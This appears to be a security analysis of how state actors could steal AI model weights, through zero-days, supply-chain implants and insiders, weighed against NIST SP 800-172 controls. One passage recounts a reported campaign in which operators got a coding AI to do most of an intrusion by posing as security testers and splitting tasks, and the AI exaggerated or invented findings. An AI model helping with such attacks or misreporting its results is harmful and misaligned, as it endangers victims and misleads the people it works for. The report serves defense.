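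A state can then keep the exploit in reserve. It has to check now and then that the exploit still works, because an ordinary update may remove the faulty code by accident. Every use risks exposing the flaw. Once the maker issues a fix, the flaw stops being a zero-day but remains useful against anyone who hasn't installed it.

Attackers can find more flaws by stealing source code. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes a campaign in which operators linked to China stole intellectual property from technology companies. The stolen material may have included source code, which would help the operators find new flaws in those companies' products and then attack their customers.

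A state has good reasons to hold several zero-days for one target. An AI developer uses many products, including browsers, phones, remote-access equipment and the software that divides one server among several users, and a flaw in one rarely gives access to the others. Modern products also have internal barriers, so an attacker may need to combine several flaws in a "chain" to take over a single device. Charrier and colleagues found multiple chains of three or more flaws in 2025. The state will also want spare zero-days in case the developer finds and reports one of the flaws in a chain.

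### How long a stockpile lasts

The best-known figures come from Ablon and Bogart, who obtained data on more than 200 zero-days from a single vulnerability research group. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after their discovery. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5. Severe flaws did not have shorter lifespans, and The Intercept (2017) reports that flaws in widely available programs did not either.

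The study's other famous number is 5.7 percent. According to the summary that Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* reproduces, this is the share of a stockpile that someone else has discovered and publicly disclosed after a year. People often describe it as the yearly chance that two parties find the same flaw, but it doesn't include flaws that a rival service finds and keeps secret.

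Suppose a state holds 20 zero-days. If outsiders find and publish 5.7 percent of them each year, the number left after two years is

20 × (1 − 0.057)² ≈ 17.8,

or about 18. This is probably too high as an estimate of how many still work, because upgrades also remove flaws that nobody has reported. The average life gives a lower figure, and an exploit seller's experience gives a much lower one. Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence told Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. The table treats each average as a constant rate of loss, which is a simplification.

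| Assumption | Left of 20 after two years | New flaws needed each year to keep 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent lost each year | 18 | 1 |
| Average life of 6.9 years | 15 | 3 |
| Average life of one year | 3 | 20 |

RAND's figures imply that a stockpile needs little upkeep, so a state can wait for a developer to train a model worth stealing, while Brown's imply that the state has to maintain a research team or a purchasing budget permanently. A chain of flaws is also likely to stop working sooner than a single flaw. If each flaw has a 75 percent chance of lasting two years, as in the middle row, and the flaws fail independently, a chain of three has a 42 percent chance of remaining usable for that long.

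These estimates are hard to choose between. RAND's data came from one group, whose collection of flaws may be unusual, and Brown gave an impression rather than a dataset. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiles worry mainly about secret rediscovery by adversaries, which RAND did not measure. RAND again found few good sources when it later gathered public data on zero-day lifespans for a Marine Corps project. The 2017 figures also predate AI systems that can search for flaws.

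### Zero-days that defenders have caught

Google counts only zero-days that someone exploited before a fix was public and that defenders later detected and disclosed.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploited zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Attributed to groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Attributed to criminal groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* gives 15 to state espionage groups and 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which are companies that sell spyware. That leaves the nine in the table for criminals. The state figure surely understates governments' use of zero-days, because governments also buy from the spyware companies and 48 cases are unattributed.

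These counts can't show how large a stockpile is, because they leave out zero-days that a state has never used or has used without getting caught. They do show that criminals can get zero-days too. In 2025, an extortion group exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before a fix was available. This fits RAND's expectation that a good criminal group could obtain an individual zero-day, though perhaps not a steady supply.

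### What governments do with flaws they learn about

A government that finds a flaw in a common product has to choose between using it and telling the maker. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. Officials from intelligence, military and civilian agencies weigh the flaw's usefulness for operations against the danger to the product's users. The charter favors disclosure in most cases, and officials are supposed to reconsider each undisclosed flaw every year. But an agency may be able to keep a flaw out of the process if it acquired the flaw under a confidentiality agreement, which companies that sell exploits have good reason to require.

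RAND's figures weaken the argument for prompt disclosure. If others rarely find the same flaw, disclosing it gives up a useful tool and protects few people. Lawfare notes that this follows only if the flaws intelligence agencies hold resemble those in RAND's sample.

A Chinese rule in force since September 1, 2021 requires makers of network products in China to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule also generally forbids publishing a flaw before a fix exists, or giving its details to foreign organizations other than the maker. The state can therefore know about a flaw while every customer is still exposed to it.

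The ministry may be passing flaws to Chinese intelligence, which the rule would make easy. Google's counts are poor evidence of whether it does, because the figures for China-linked groups fell and then rose again, and they cover only detected attacks. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told Cybersecurity Dive that these groups have "a significant zero-day development ecosystem that includes industry, academia, and government". Such an ecosystem could keep a stockpile supplied without the reporting rule. Charrier and colleagues also think that the groups increasingly share exploits, so a developer that is a low priority for one group may still face a good exploit that another group found.

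### Defenses against a flaw nobody has reported

Five requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 are especially relevant to unknown flaws. The table shows the likely effect of each on an outside attacker, inferred from what the requirement does.

| Requirement | Attacker with one zero-day | Attacker with a chain and spares |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Takes over a machine from which the weights are out of reach | Has to spend a flaw at each boundary, and may be noticed at any of them |
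| Diversity of components | Can attack only one kind of product | Needs a flaw for every kind of product on the route |
| Periodic refresh from a trusted state | Loses access and has to risk the same exploit again | Loses access but can return by another route |
| Deception | May give away the only exploit on a worthless target | Loses one exploit and some time |
| Integrity checks | Has trouble leaving altered software behind, so a restart may end the access | May have another flaw that defeats the check |

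Isolation probably does the most to protect model weights. NIST SP 800-172 allows anything from labels that restrict where data can go to complete physical separation of machines. In one intermediate option, which suits AI research quite well, staff work on the protected system through a remote desktop that cannot transfer files unless two people approve. A researcher, or an intruder who had taken over the researcher's account, could then run experiments on a model but not copy it to a laptop.

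The weak point is the equipment that enforces the separation. Ross and colleagues warn that isolation technology can be an attractive target with its own vulnerabilities. Google's figures are consistent with this: 21 of the zero-days of 2025 were in security and networking products, and just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups focused on such devices. Most routers and similar devices at the edge of a network cannot run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers, so an attacker who gets into one may stay unnoticed.

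Using different products can lower or raise an attacker's chance of success, depending on how they are arranged. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of holding a working exploit for any given product, independently of the others. If the weights are behind two firewalls of the same make, one exploit gets through both, so the chance of success is 30 percent. If the firewalls are of different makes, the attacker needs two exploits, and the chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But if the developer keeps copies of the weights on two kinds of server, an exploit for either kind is enough, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent.

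NIST's main argument for diversity is that malicious code spreads easily among identical machines. This matters a great deal if the attacker wants to disable all of them, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. To protect confidentiality, a developer should therefore use different products in successive layers and be wary of variety among the machines that hold the weights. SP 800-172 suggests layering of this kind, with one company's encrypted connection running inside another's. It also acknowledges that different components may introduce new vulnerabilities and that small organizations may find the requirement impractical.

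Regularly rebuilding a system from a trusted copy is useful mainly because the organization doesn't have to know whether anyone has broken in. Its value to a developer depends on how fast an intruder can move data. An intruder can copy a terabyte in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, so a nightly rebuild wouldn't prevent the theft. An intruder who sends only 10 megabits per second to stay unnoticed needs more than nine days, and would have to break in again after each rebuild.

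Rebuilding a system also restores the original flaw, unless a fix has come out in the meantime. The intruder can then use the same exploit again, although each attempt gives the defenders another chance to see it. Very frequent rebuilds can also make a system unstable, which would be a serious problem for machines in the middle of a training run lasting weeks.

Besides setting up decoy machines, an organization can deceive intruders by planting false passwords and watching for anyone who tries them, or by mixing false files with real ones so that a thief is unsure what the stolen files are worth. A thief who has to copy slowly could waste days on a fake set of model weights. But the thief can expose the fake by running it, and an intruder who sees which file the customer-facing servers load can tell which weights are real.

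Integrity checks confirm that software is what its maker signed, usually with a digital signature or a chip that checks each program as the machine starts. Software with a zero-day passes these checks because the flaw is in the genuine version. The checks help after a break-in, when the intruder wants to replace part of the system to survive a restart. An intruder who needs only a few hours on the machine can avoid them by staying in its working memory.

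Another requirement does address unknown flaws at their source, by asking organizations to verify that critical software and hardware work correctly, in the strictest case by mathematical proof. NIST says that such proofs take a long time and that makers of commercial operating systems generally don't use them. An AI developer might be able to complete one for a small program that controls every transfer of the model weights, but is unlikely to do so for the whole system around it.

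### What AI-driven discovery changes

The long lifetimes RAND found depended on flaws being hard to find and on different people tending to find different ones. AI could undermine both conditions. If many organizations run similar models over the same code, they may find the same flaws at about the same time. If the share of flaws that others find and publish each year rose from 5.7 percent to 50 percent, a stockpile of 20 would shrink to five in two years. The state could also find replacements faster, so it might gain from fast researchers but lose much of the benefit of its stockpile.

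In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI. The exploit bypasses the second login step in a popular administration tool, but works only for someone who already has a valid password. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it and told the tool's maker. The exploit was possible because a programmer had written a mistaken exception into the login rules. Conventional testing tools look mostly for crashes and tend to miss such errors, whereas a language model can sometimes detect that the exception contradicts the program's purpose.

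Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Those clues are better evidence that AI helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw. The same report describes a North Korean group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. This would speed up the group's attacks on organizations that are slow to update, but it isn't the same as discovering zero-days.

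The best-documented state-linked case is a campaign from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used the coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

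Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. After a break-in, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

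This is a company's account of the misuse of its own product, and outsiders can't verify the attribution from it. The attack was less technically advanced than the word "state-sponsored" suggests. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, standard tools, and Anthropic mentions no zero-day in a widely used product. The enhanced requirements would probably have worked well against it. For example, a system that makes several requests per second and tries every password it finds on every machine it can reach is likely to try a planted password.

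The UK's AI Security Institute tests a related ability on simulated company networks, where a model has to link many steps from first entry to full control. Success on such a network is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack with little help. It is weaker evidence that the model could breach a developer with decoys and analysts on duty, unless the simulation includes them.

### Whether defenders or mid-tier attackers gain more

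AI that finds software flaws may favor defenders because they can search first. A software maker has its own source code and can check a program before releasing it, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. Google already uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. If an old program contains a limited number of serious flaws, thorough searching should eventually leave few to find, and a stockpile of undisclosed flaws that a state built up over a decade could lose much of its value in a few years. Leading AI developers are unusually well placed to benefit, because they can check their own systems with their newest models before anyone else has access to those models.

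People who expect attackers to gain emphasize that a fix protects nobody until people install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker fixed, and AI makes this faster. An AI developer can update its own code in hours, but it depends on suppliers for fixes to its routers, chips and cloud services.

Mid-tier attackers have the most to gain from easier discovery of vulnerabilities, since the top states already have zero-days. If a criminal group (OC3) can now find a new flaw whenever a defender fixes one, it now has one of the main advantages that a state's routine operations (OC4) had over it in RAND's 2024 scores. It still can't easily place an agent in the company or intercept a delivery, but a developer that adopted SP 800-172 to withstand OC3 may increasingly face network attacks closer to OC4's.

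Both arguments are plausible, and the balance probably differs across a developer's systems. The developer's own software should become safer, because the developer controls both the search for flaws and their repair. Equipment that it cannot inspect or quickly update, including many of the devices that keep the weights isolated, may become more dangerous for some years.

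## Hardware and software altered before delivery

A Tier V state can add a flaw to a product before it reaches the buyer, instead of finding a zero-day. An AI developer that keeps every system updated might therefore give the intruder access by installing an altered update. Many of the supply chain requirements in SP 800-172 depend on records and checks that can miss a well-made implant (hidden code or hardware).

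### Four points of tampering

| Point | Who can reach it | Who receives the altered product | What the buyer could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer's staff, and firms that supply it with ready-made circuits or code | Every customer | Very little, because each unit matches the design |
| Manufacture | Factories and their subcontractors | Usually a batch | Differences from the design files, if the buyer can get them |
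| Shipment | Carriers, warehouses, resellers and customs officers | One chosen buyer | Broken seals, delays, extra parts, differences from other units |
| Update | The maker's programmers, or anyone who takes over the systems they use | Every customer, or a selected few | Odd behavior after installation |

An attacker who tampers with a product early gets an implant that is hard to recognize, but can't easily choose who receives the product. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, is the best-known example of tampering with a design. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines, which more than 100 governments bought. Customers who inspected their machines would have found them exactly as the manufacturer had built them.

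Tampering with a shipment is much more selective, but the buyer's machine then differs from everyone else's. Software updates are unusual because attackers can send the same altered code to thousands of customers and then activate it only at the ones they are targeting.

### Project GUNMAN

The best-documented case of altered hardware involved IBM Selectric typewriters. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered Selectrics reached the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. According to the Defense Science Board, Soviet operatives replaced a part called the comb support bar with one that looked the same from outside but contained electronics. The device sent nearly every keystroke by radio to a nearby listening post. Encrypting the documents afterwards did not protect them, because the Soviets already had the text.

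The implants were advanced for their time, with circuits that included technology engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had never seen. They used parts of the typewriter as an antenna and transmitted in short bursts to defeat the equipment American security teams used to search for bugs. They were also easy to install and maintain. The Soviets inserted them at customs checkpoints, where they had free access to the shipments.

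The Soviets had planted so many microphones over the years that American officials assumed all Soviet bugs were audio devices, and looked for those. The new embassy building, begun in 1979, contained so many microphones that the United States eventually rejected it.

The discovery began with a tip from an allied service that had suffered a similar attack. The Defense Science Board thought the Americans would probably not have found the implants without that tip. Even with it, recovering the equipment and finding the alteration took several months. About 25 NSA engineers worked six days a week and X-rayed the machines. They found the implants on July 23, 1984, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024). At first they disagreed about what the X-rays showed, because IBM itself might have added memory circuits to the typewriter. They needed more time to work out how the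 device operated. The board's account cites the NSA's history of the project, Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy*.

These engineers had a strong reason to search, few machines to check, and circuits that were simple by today's standards. An AI developer with thousands of servers and no tip would be in a much worse position.

### Interception in transit

The United States has used similar methods. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 that describes how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to foreign targets. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the agency, repackaged it and sent it on. The document calls these some of the most productive operations of the agency's hacking unit. Photographs show employees opening a box with a Cisco label. Cisco later began sending some equipment to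 addresses unconnected with the real customer. This makes it harder for an attacker to identify the right box, but it doesn't protect a customer whose order the attacker already knows about.

This is strong evidence that a top service can routinely intercept network equipment, but weaker evidence that a foreign service could easily intercept equipment bound for an American AI developer. The Soviet Union controlled the customs checkpoints that the typewriters passed through. A foreign service has no such control at an American port, so it would need a source at a carrier, warehouse or supplier, or access to the parts while they are still abroad. Getting access abroad may not be very difficult, because servers contain parts from many countries.

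In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of servers with advanced AI chips. The trackers were meant to help enforce export controls by showing whether anyone diverted the servers to China. Most were in the packaging, but some were reportedly inside the servers. Nothing in the report suggests that they read data, but someone who can hide a tracker inside a server could hide something else there. Smugglers had reportedly begun to search for the trackers, which are much easier to find than an altered chip because they are separate objects that don't belong in the shipment.

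### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company, at factories in China. According to the article, the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in detail. The Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021.

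No one has publicly produced one of the altered boards. This counts considerably against the story, since there were almost 30 reported victims and people have had several years to find a board, though a government that had the boards might keep them secret. The attack would be feasible, whether or not it happened. A developer shouldn't treat the report as an established case, or take the lack of a board as proof that nobody alters hardware in factories.

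### SolarWinds

The leading software case, which is undisputed, involved Orion, a network management product made by the American company SolarWinds. Intruders whom the United States government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into the system that turned SolarWinds' source code into a finished program. When this process started, their malware swapped in an altered file, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the resulting program and distributed it in updates from March 2020.

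About 18,000 customers installed an affected update. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted its operators, who pursued only a small fraction of the victims. The White House later put that group at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the operation in December 2020 after noticing that someone had registered an unfamiliar device to an employee's account.

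The customers exposed were those who updated promptly, which is usually good advice. The altered software also had a valid signature, because the SVR had changed the code before SolarWinds signed it. A signature proves only that the software came from the holder of the maker's signing key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

### Supply chain requirements in the 2021 edition

Two requirements in NIST SP 800-172 (2021) deal directly with suppliers. The first is to assess, respond to and monitor supply chain risks. The second is to keep a plan for managing those risks and update it at a set interval. In the discussion of these requirements, Ross and colleagues list counterfeit parts, theft, poor delivery practices and malicious code among the dangers. They suggest that analyzing the risks can identify components that need extra protection.

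Deciding where to look is useful, but it doesn't find an implant. Buyers often assess a supplier by sending it a questionnaire about its security. SolarWinds could have answered one honestly but incorrectly in the spring of 2020, because it didn't know about the intruders. Even a manufacturer with perfect security will give misleading answers if someone alters a server after it leaves the factory.

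A third requirement is to check the integrity of important software using signatures or a root of trust, such as a chip that checks each program at startup. This protects well against someone who opens a server in transit and replaces its firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its parts. The server should refuse to run the replacement because it lacks the maker's signature.

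The check can miss an altered chip, because the chip can run correct firmware with valid signatures while its circuits do something extra. The check also covers only the software that the organization or agency lists as critical or essential. A company that lists its operating systems but forgets the firmware of its network cards could meet the requirement without checking that firmware.

The requirement to verify that critical hardware works correctly offers little help here, because the only method it gives as an example is mathematical proof. CMMC Level 3 omits this requirement but keeps the supplier assessment, the plan and the signature check.

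### What Revision 3 adds

The September 2025 draft of Revision 3 replaces the two supplier requirements with a family of five. The final text may word them differently.

- **Notification agreements:** suppliers agree to report compromises in the supply chain, share the results of audits, or both.
- **Inspection:** the organization examines chosen systems or components for tampering, at random, at set intervals or when something suggests a need.
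- **Component authenticity:** the organization has procedures to detect counterfeit parts and keep them out, and reports any it finds.
- **Provenance:** the organization keeps a history of where a system or component came from, who has owned it, where it has been and how it has changed.
- **Pedigree:** the organization checks what critical products contain and where they came from, using evidence such as serial numbers and firmware hashes (short fingerprints that change if the firmware does).

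Two requirements in other families also matter here. "Supplier diversity" requires the organization to buy certain safeguards from different companies. "Specialization", the only requirement in the acquisition family, requires it to design, modify or add to important systems to make them more trustworthy. A large cloud company could do this by designing its own server boards or security chips, but few other organizations could afford to.

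The supply chain family has no separate requirement for tamper resistance, which the draft mentions only as something that anti-counterfeiting procedures support. SP 800-53, from which NIST took the enhanced requirements, has a control that requires a tamper protection program. The discussion in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* calls this essential for protecting components during distribution and use. A developer could still adopt this control, for instance by requiring sealed server cases that record when someone opens them.

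The next table tests the main requirements against four implants. The entries are inferences from what each requirement does.

| Requirement | Firmware replaced in transit | Extra part on a circuit board | Altered chip running correct firmware | Update altered before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier assessment and plan | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Signature check or root of trust | Usually catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
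| Inspection | Catches it if inspectors read the firmware | May catch it | Very unlikely to catch it | Misses it |
| Component authenticity | Probably misses it | May catch it | Catches only a crude substitute | Misses it |
| Provenance | May reveal an unexplained stop | May reveal an unexplained stop | May reveal an unexplained stop | Probably misses it |
| Pedigree | Catches it if hashes are included | May catch it | Rarely catches it | Probably misses it |

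The table omits notification agreements because they help only after someone has found the implant. They can still help substantially, because a developer that hears within a day that its supplier was compromised can disconnect the product before the attacker uses the implant. The SVR, for example, took time to choose which of its 18,000 potential victims to pursue.

A list of a program's components would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds update, since the product contained the expected components. A better check is for a second team to independently build the program from the same source code and compare the results. This works only if the maker releases the source code or arranges the comparison itself, and if the intruder hasn't altered the source as well.

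### What inspection can establish

SP 800-53 mentions, in *SR-4 Provenance*, broken seals, wrong labels and inconsistent packaging as signs that a buyer can notice before accepting a delivery. Checking for these can catch careless tampering, but the NSA document describes repackaging as an ordinary step of the job, so a top service would presumably get the seals right.

The draft allows an organization to inspect only when it has a reason to, such as a change in packaging or factory location. This saves a lot of work but would fail against a good implant. The embassy's typewriters showed no such sign for eight years. NIST's separate supply chain guidance is stricter and calls for inspecting critical components before use and periodically afterwards, according to myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*.

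Opening the machine and photographing or X-raying its boards can reveal a part that shouldn't be there. But inspectors need to know which parts belong, and manufacturers often substitute equivalent parts when one runs short. Anyone comparing server boards faces the same kind of question the NSA did when it argued over whether IBM had added memory circuits.

The Defense Science Board describes an attack in which someone replaces the circuit inside a chip's package with a different one. The replacement behaves normally until a trigger activates it, such as a particular input or a software update. It could then leak information, give wrong results or destroy the processor. Functional tests won't detect the replacement unless they happen to include the trigger.

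A laboratory can identify such a circuit by removing the chip's layers one at a time and photographing each, but this destroys the chip. The developer would have to infer the condition of the chips it was using from the ones it had destroyed. The work is also enormous, since a chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI accelerator announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, and a buyer doesn't have the design files to compare them with.

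Even accidental flaws can escape the designer's own tests. The board's example is an arithmetic flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, discovered in 1994, shortly after the chip went on sale. Someone who plants a flaw can make it much less likely to appear.

Inspection can therefore show that a unit contains a known kind of implant or differs from a trusted example, but not that it has no implant. A thorough inspection that finds nothing should still make a cheap implant less likely.

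### Why sampling fails against a targeted shipment

Checking a random sample works well for manufacturing defects, which affect many units. An attacker who can choose the shipment needs to alter very few. If a developer has *N* servers, inspects *n* of them at random and always recognizes an implant, its chance of finding at least one of *k* altered servers is approximately

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

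The table assumes that the developer inspects 100 of its 10,000 servers. In the last column, inspectors are also assumed to recognize an implant only half the time, and the real rate may be lower.

| Altered servers | Chance of finding one, perfect inspection | Chance of finding one, half recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered server among 10,000, the developer would have to inspect 9,500 of them perfectly. If a proper inspection took one person two days, this would take 19,000 working days, or more than 80 years for one person. A team of 80 could do it in about a year, but by then the developer would want to replace some of the servers.

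Random inspection is still of some use against factory tampering, which may affect a whole batch. It may also deter an attacker who expects serious consequences if anyone finds even one implant.

### Attestation and its limits

Attestation lets a machine prove which software it is running, and unlike inspection it can cover every unit. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip computes a hash of each piece of firmware and signs the list of hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A separate server checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected values, and releases the key that decrypts the model weights only if both checks pass. The procedure is quick enough for a developer to repeat at each restart.

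The draft's pedigree requirement comes close to mandating attestation, since it mentions firmware measurements "tightly bound to the hardware". Attestation would be very effective against replaced firmware. But the evidence comes from the chip, and an altered chip can report the correct values while its extra circuits do something else. Parts that aren't involved in attestation, such as a power supply or a component added to the board, don't appear in the report.

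Physical access can also expose the signing key. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from machines with Intel processors. Someone with such a key can make an untrustworthy machine look trustworthy. An attacker who intercepts a shipment has the physical access this kind of attack needs and could take the key before the server reaches the developer.

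### The parts of an AI cluster

An AI developer trains and runs its models on clusters of servers. Each server usually contains several accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the calculations. Many other parts of a cluster contain small computers with their own firmware.

| Part | What an implant could reach | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The weights, while the model is running | Too complex for a buyer to examine |
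| Management controller | Control over the server, even when its main system is off | Runs separate software that ordinary security tools don't watch |
| Network card | Data entering or leaving the server, and often its memory | Has its own processor and firmware |
| Optical module, which connects a fiber cable | Data on one link | Small, sealed and easy to swap |
| Power or cooling controller | Usually no weights, but it could shut down machines or offer a way into a network | Often comes from suppliers of building equipment |

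The management controller is probably the most attractive of these for an intelligence service. It lets staff restart a server and reinstall its software remotely, which an intruder would also want to do. It is also much simpler to alter than an accelerator, and the chips Bloomberg described were supposedly connected to it.

The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 asks organizations either to apply the enhanced requirements to power and cooling equipment or to keep it on separate networks. It notes that the devices' connections are generally unencrypted and that nobody monitors them. A separate network is a good defense against an implant in a cooling controller, at least when the attacker's aim is theft.

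A cluster's parts come from few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading accelerators, and another, ASPEED, supplies most server management controllers. A developer can't avoid a problem at either company by buying elsewhere. The draft's supplier diversity requirement applies to safeguards, so it doesn't address this dependence. But a few companies with a great deal to lose are easier for governments and large customers to scrutinize than hundreds of small ones.

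Replacement parts may be a better target than the original order. Parts fail all the time in a large cluster, and the supplier sends each replacement in a small package to a known address, where technicians want to get the machine working again quickly. A developer could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by buying spares in bulk well in advance and storing them securely. An attacker would then struggle to predict which server a part will end up in.

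Many developers rent their clusters, so the cloud provider receives and inspects the hardware. A developer that adopts the catalogue voluntarily has to negotiate the inspection terms itself, and may get little more than a statement that the provider inspects its equipment.

### Identical units and the need to get data out

A cluster has an advantage over an embassy in detecting altered hardware because it contains thousands of nearly identical machines. A developer can compare their weight, power use, X-ray images and firmware hashes, and investigate any that differ. It doesn't need the design files because the other machines serve as the reference. An attacker could avoid creating such differences by altering every server, but would then run a much greater risk that some customer would notice.

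This is a good argument against tampering in transit if the developer actually makes the comparisons, but a much weaker one against tampering at the design stage, where all the units match. Comparisons can also miss an altered chip that doesn't look unusual, and they can raise false alarms. If one percent of genuine servers look unusual because the manufacturer substituted a part, a developer with 10,000 servers has to investigate 100 genuine ones to find a single altered one.

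An implant that reads the weights also has to get them out of the building. The typewriter implants could use a small radio because typed text contains little data. A radio sending one megabit per second would need about 93 days of continuous transmission to send a terabyte, and metal racks and walls could weaken its signal. The implant would more likely have to use the developer's own network, where limits on outbound data might stop it and monitoring might reveal it. Ross and colleagues mention large file transfers and signals to external systems as behavior to watch for.

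But an implant could help steal the weights without sending them out itself. It could steal an encryption key, which fits into a single network message, or let in an intruder who then takes the weights by other means. An implant meant for sabotage might never send anything. An implant would be most dangerous in a device that enforces the limits on outbound data, because it could let the weights through and leave no record.

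A developer has perhaps a few dozen of those devices, compared with thousands of servers. With so few, it can inspect all of them, buy them through a company that doesn't reveal the final customer, and place products from two unrelated suppliers one behind the other, so that an attacker has to alter both.

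## Recruited, coerced and planted insiders

An insider is an employee, contractor or other trusted person who misuses the access an organization has granted. At an AI developer, an engineer may already be able to open the model weights or read the code that produced them, so an intelligence service that recruits that engineer doesn't need a zero-day or an altered server. SP 800-172 has requirements for screening staff, restricting people who come under suspicion and having two people approve sensitive actions. These offer fair protection against an employee acting alone, but a state can choose whom to approach and support that person for years.

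### Four kinds of insider

A volunteer decides on their own to take material, perhaps out of greed, resentment or loyalty to another country. A paid recruit accepts an outsider's offer. A coerced insider gives in to a threat, for instance that police abroad will arrest a relative or revive an old criminal charge. A planted agent takes the job in order to steal.

| Insider | What a criminal group can do | What a state can add |
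|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Buy the material | A safe country to live in, and companies or institutes that can use the material |
| Paid recruit | Pay a bribe | Years of patience, payments disguised as grants or fees, a post for a relative |
| Coerced person | Blackmail or threaten, at the risk of arrest | Power over relatives' jobs, passports and liberty |
| Planted agent | Invent a career history, usually for a quick theft | Real training and references, official documents, time to wait for a promotion |

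States differ most from gangs in their power to coerce. A gang that threatens an engineer's parents commits a crime, and the local police may act, whereas a government can question the parents lawfully or withhold their passports. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organizations to assist intelligence work, though this doesn't show that any particular person has been told to do so.

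Known cases suggest that coercion is uncommon. In a Defense Department study of Americans caught spying since 1947, Katherine Herbig found that most had volunteered and very few had acted under threat. But most of those people probably had little to fear from a foreign police force, whereas leading AI developers employ many researchers with close family in China. A coerced insider may also receive no money for an investigator to trace.

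### Screening and adverse information

The baseline requires contractors to screen people before giving them access to CUI. According to CSF Tools' *3.9*, this screening covers conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability and stability. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 adds enhanced screening and regular reviews of each person's position and access, but leaves the type of screening and the interval between reviews for the organization to define. Its only example of enhanced screening is "additional background checks", so one contractor might interview former colleagues while another runs a second search of criminal records.

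Background checks cover a person's past and might turn up debts, a false degree or a conviction. But an engineer who joined with a clean record in 2024 might learn in 2026 that police abroad have detained her brother, which no one could have predicted from her file. Repeating the check may not help, because the databases an American employer can search are unlikely to include the arrest.

The government can ask far more of people who need a security clearance. Applicants fill in a long form about foreign relatives and contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses. Investigators interview people who know them, and some agencies add a polygraph. Automated checks continue after approval, and clearance holders must report foreign travel and close foreign contacts.

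A private employer has much less freedom. Under federal law, it generally:

- needs the applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it
- cannot use a lie detector in hiring
- cannot reject people because of their national origin
- cannot prefer citizens to refugees or most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it

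An employer may ask about relatives abroad, but a rejected applicant could use the question as evidence of discrimination. A contractor whose agency requires enhanced screening would therefore probably have a stronger legal defense than a developer that adopts the same requirement voluntarily.

The other personnel requirement of 2021 applies when "adverse information" raises doubts about whether someone should keep access to CUI. The organization must protect its systems while it resolves the matter, for instance by limiting the person's access or auditing their actions. This can work against any kind of insider, including one who came under pressure recently, but only if the organization learns of the problem. A private company may depend on a tip from a colleague or the FBI.

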